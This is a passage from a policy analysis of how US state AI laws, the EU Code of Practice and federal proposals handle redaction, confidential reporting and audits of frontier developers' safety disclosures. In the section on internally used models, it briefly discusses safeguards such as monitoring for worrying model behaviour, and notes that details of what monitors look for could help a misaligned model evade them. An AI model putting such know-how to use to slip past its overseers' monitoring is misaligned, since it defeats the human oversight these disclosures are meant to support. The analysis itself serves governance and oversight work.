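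| Illinois | The same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Redacted audit report | Yearly auditor, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports | Depends on the developer's use of outside evaluators |

The American states receive some information that the public does not, mainly incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. In California, the developer can set any reasonable schedule for these summaries, while in New York the office has to agree to any schedule other than the standard three months.

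California must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". Its law lets officials share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention sharing the summaries. New York's law lets the office share both with other government bodies. That would help if, for example, a state official with no background in biology needed a federal expert to read a summary, but more people would hold copies.

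### When to publish, and in what form

Publishing a fact often becomes less dangerous over time. The gap in the invented filter is dangerous for six weeks, and a plan to launch a model is secret only until the launch. None of the three state laws requires a developer to restore a redacted passage once the reason for removing it has gone, so a developer could close a gap and keep its description redacted forever. Giving each redaction an expiry date would solve most of this problem. After that date, the developer would have to publish the passage or justify the secrecy again. Details of how a company protects its model weights could stay secret for longer, because some of them remain useful to a thief for years.

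Another way to protect a secret is to publish combined figures for several developers, as California will do from 1 January 2027 in its yearly reports on critical safety incidents. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. All three states must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

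Combining figures works badly when there are few companies. Suppose a government reports that four developers use an average of 40% of their computing for internal research. A developer that uses 70% can work out that the other three use an average of 30%, because

(4 × 40 − 70)/3 = 30.

If there were only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. An anonymous incident is also easy to identify if it was the only serious one of the year and newspapers have already covered it. The yearly reports may therefore have to be very general, or come out late enough that the details no longer matter.

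Omissions can be easier to spot in a standard format than in ordinary prose. Suppose the law listed ten tests and required each developer to mark every one as "result published", "result withheld" or "not tested". Readers would then know whether a developer had withheld a result or not run the test, which they usually can't tell from a system card. Illinois's machine-readable summaries are a step towards this, but the Act sets no common list of tests.

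A fixed list would also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues propose two public tests of research and coding skill, but note that the best models may soon score too highly for the results to be informative. They also recognise that developers might treat a list of recommended disclosures as the most they need to publish. Regulators would have to revise the list regularly. New York's office is better placed to do this than California's agencies because it can add publication requirements by regulation.

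### Redactions that outsiders have judged

Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example of an outside check. Their report was voluntary, and SB 53's redaction clause did not apply to it. Because the investigators had read the full material, they could tell the public that OpenAI had withheld much of the agents' raw reasoning to protect intellectual property, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

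That is much more useful than the same assurance from OpenAI. But the investigators wanted companies to remain open to such reviews, and this influenced some of their decisions about redaction. An auditor whom the developer can replace next year has a similar reason to be accommodating, even with no financial interest in the company.

The case also suggests that SB 53's grounds for withholding may be narrower than companies are used to. Intellectual property includes patents and copyright as well as trade secrets. If OpenAI had removed the same passages from a document required by SB 53, it would have had to show that they contained trade secrets or met another of the law's grounds. Raw reasoning might well qualify, since rivals could use it to train their own models, but a developer should have to argue this for particular passages.

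Other outside reviewers have had wide access, but their reviews did not test redactions as clearly. For a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. METR has since assessed the risks of models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first such assessment to cover several companies.

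Existing documents are particularly valuable to a reviewer because they were not written for publication. A reviewer who sees only a draft of the public report can judge the redactions but not what the company left out of the draft. Illinois auditors may be able to identify such omissions, since the Act gives them access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, not just the unredacted reports.

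### A proposal for models that companies use themselves

SB 53's public disclosure is weakest for developers' use of their own models. The law requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risk assessments but does not specify what facts the summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues offer 15 questions that developers could answer, publicly or privately, about models they deploy internally.

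The definition covers any model that carries out privileged tasks, which include AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's main computer systems. A model that customers can also use counts if the company gives it these tasks. This makes sense because a public model with access to the training systems could do more damage than a secret one that only drafts emails.

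| Subject | Example of a question | Possible harm from publishing the answer | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? | Rivals learn about research plans and may speed up their own | Tell regulators and auditors first, and publish after a short delay |
| Usage | For how long do models work without human direction? | Rivals learn about working methods, and the public may object | Publish a general description and share details in confidence |
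| Safeguards | How has the company tried to defeat its own monitoring? | Attackers or misaligned models learn what to avoid | Publish a redacted or general account |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid, and who has access? | Weak rules embarrass the company or give rivals an excuse | Publish a summary and keep detailed reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues recognise that answering all 15 questions would be a burden, so they give priority to four:

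1. which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them;
2. how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
3. which safeguards it applies to the internal models;
4. what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The answer to the fourth question is probably the best candidate for publication. A company could report that experts review 60% of changes, and readers could track whether that share fell as models took over more of the work. The figure would reveal little about the company's technology. An attacker would gain something from knowing that nobody reviews the other 40%, but would still need access to the systems. The first and third questions would be harder to answer usefully in public, because a precise account of what the monitors look for could help a model or a dishonest employee avoid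 them.

The researchers propose a new report whenever a company's use of these models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer regular reports to extra pages in system cards because a company can use a model for months without releasing anything. If little has changed, the company could mostly confirm its last report. Because large developers already have to send California regular summaries, they could publish redacted versions at fairly low cost.

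The proposal does not settle which answers should be public, so for now developers would decide this themselves. It also provides no way to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, because a company that expects large profits from automating its research may worry more about a delay than about a maximum fine of $1 million.

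Publishing answers on governance could also lower standards. A developer might point to a rival's weaker rules to justify weak rules of its own, and OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors allows something close to this. Confidential reporting would prevent that, but it would also keep customers and staff from putting pressure on the company with weaker rules.

New York could adopt much of the proposal by regulation, and the 15 questions would give its internal-use summaries a common structure. California would have to rely more on persuasion.

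### Do companies remove too much, and could a regulator tell?

Critics expect companies to redact too much because publishing a real secret could lose them a lot of money, while removing a harmless passage has almost no downside if nobody reads the original. Companies do have this incentive, but there is little evidence yet of how often they act on it. The question is harder to answer when documents lack detail, since they contain little to redact.

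Random checks could reduce the temptation cheaply. Suppose a framework contains 40 redactions, of which ten are unjustified. An official who reads five of the originals, chosen at random, will find at least one of the unjustified redactions with a probability of

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.78.

A 78% chance that a bad redaction would be discovered would make most lawyers more careful. This deterrent works only if an official has the right to read the redacted passages and can recognise a bad redaction, and if the company suffers some consequence. SB 53 provides the consequence but does not give officials routine access to the redacted passages.

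Officials may also lack the skill to judge redactions. A lawyer can probably tell that a company has blacked out an embarrassing admission, but it takes a security expert to judge whether a description of a filter would help an attacker, and still more knowledge to judge whether the filter is adequate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* argues that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models for officials to verify companies' claims.

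Competition for such people is strong. Among the contributors to that report, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. New York and Illinois partly address this by charging large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws, which SB 53 does not do. Even with that money, state salaries may not compete with what developers pay, so states will probably need outside experts for the more technical questions.

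Confidential reports are still worth sending to a weak agency. Officials can keep the full text and consult experts after an incident, and a company that knows this has some reason to be honest. But the agency's weakness is a reason to doubt that confidential reporting can replace publication, because a company discloses very little in practice if the only people who read its report cannot understand it.

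Collecting the originals in one place also means a thief could steal several companies' secrets at once. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In January 2024 hackers entered a federal system that held security plans for chemical plants, although the agency in charge found no evidence that they had taken any.

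At present, this objection applies only weakly to the American state laws. The states mostly receive summaries, incident reports and documents that the public can also read. A good summary of internal risks would interest a foreign spy but would be much less valuable than a company's plan for protecting its model weights. The European AI Office has more to protect because it receives full frameworks and model reports.

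A regulator can also read a document without keeping it. Illinois allows developers to require that auditors work on site and to forbid copying, and officials could accept the same conditions for the most sensitive passages. They would then depend on the developer to keep the originals intact, so SB 53's five-year retention rule would need strict enforcement. For most other material, a secure government copy is probably worth the risk, since officials may need it quickly in an emergency.

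### What the federal proposals would publish

Several federal proposals would change this balance between public and confidential disclosure. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, is closest to the state laws. According to the National Law Review, it would require model cards (short reports on individual models), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also create a uniform national standard to prevent states from setting different rules.

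The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down a model and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its most useful provision for disclosure would require developers to preserve forensic records after an incident, because officials can't check a company's account if the company has deleted the evidence.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also published blueprints for federal legislation. Anthropic had already proposed in July 2025 that the largest developers should have to publish safety frameworks and system cards, with redactions for sensitive information.

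Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a more demanding plan. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, or begun to, and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It sorts their disclosures by reader:

| Information | Reader under ARI's plan |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The public, through a federal catalogue |
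| Test results for publicly released models | The public, at the time of release |
| Regular risk reports | The public |
| Quarterly figures on how far AI does the company's research | The government, in confidence |
| Significant changes in that automation | The government, within four business days |
| Summaries of safety, testing and human oversight in automated research | The public |
| Combined figures from all developers | The public, once a year |

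The confidential figures would include the share of computing that a company gives to AI systems working by themselves, and the share of those systems' output that a human examines. ARI would publish summaries only on safety, testing and oversight because it considers these less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. This division is sensible because a rival could use a precise computing figure to judge whether it was falling behind, while the public mostly needs to know whether humans still check the work. But the yearly combined figures would have to be rough because the plan covers only a handful of companies.

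ARI also proposes rules for who checks developers. Government examiners would test whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers could later take over much of the testing of whether developers follow their frameworks, but not the testing against federal standards. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, which would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one company. In the last phase, the government would assign one of the two verifiers for each kind of risk. These rules would make verifiers more independent than Illinois's auditors, whom the developers choose and pay directly.

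ARI's plan also addresses the fear that companies will avoid tests whose results they would have to disclose. The government could not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. A bad result could still lead to stricter oversight, so some reluctance to test would remain, but minimum testing standards would make it harder for companies to avoid testing.

The proposals differ most on state law. A uniform national standard could displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois, including any publication duties that Congress did not include in it. ARI's proposal would let federal compliance replace a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well, and states could still demand more. Illinois might therefore keep requiring developers to publish audit reports unless federal examinations produced something that protected the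 public equally well.

All three state laws already let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved.

| State | What a federal rule can replace | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California | The state's incident-reporting requirements | The federal standards are equivalent or stricter |
| New York | The duty to report incidents to the state | The same, and the developer sends the state copies of its federal reports |
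| Illinois | Duties under the whole Act, as far as the federal rule covers them | The federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits |

California could approve a federal rule that sends incident reports only to the federal government, because the rule does not have to require reports to the state. State officials might then learn less than they do now. New York avoids this by requiring copies of the reports. Illinois would let a federal rule replace more of its law, but only if developers are still audited, so the audit is the one part of that law a developer could not avoid by following the federal rule instead.
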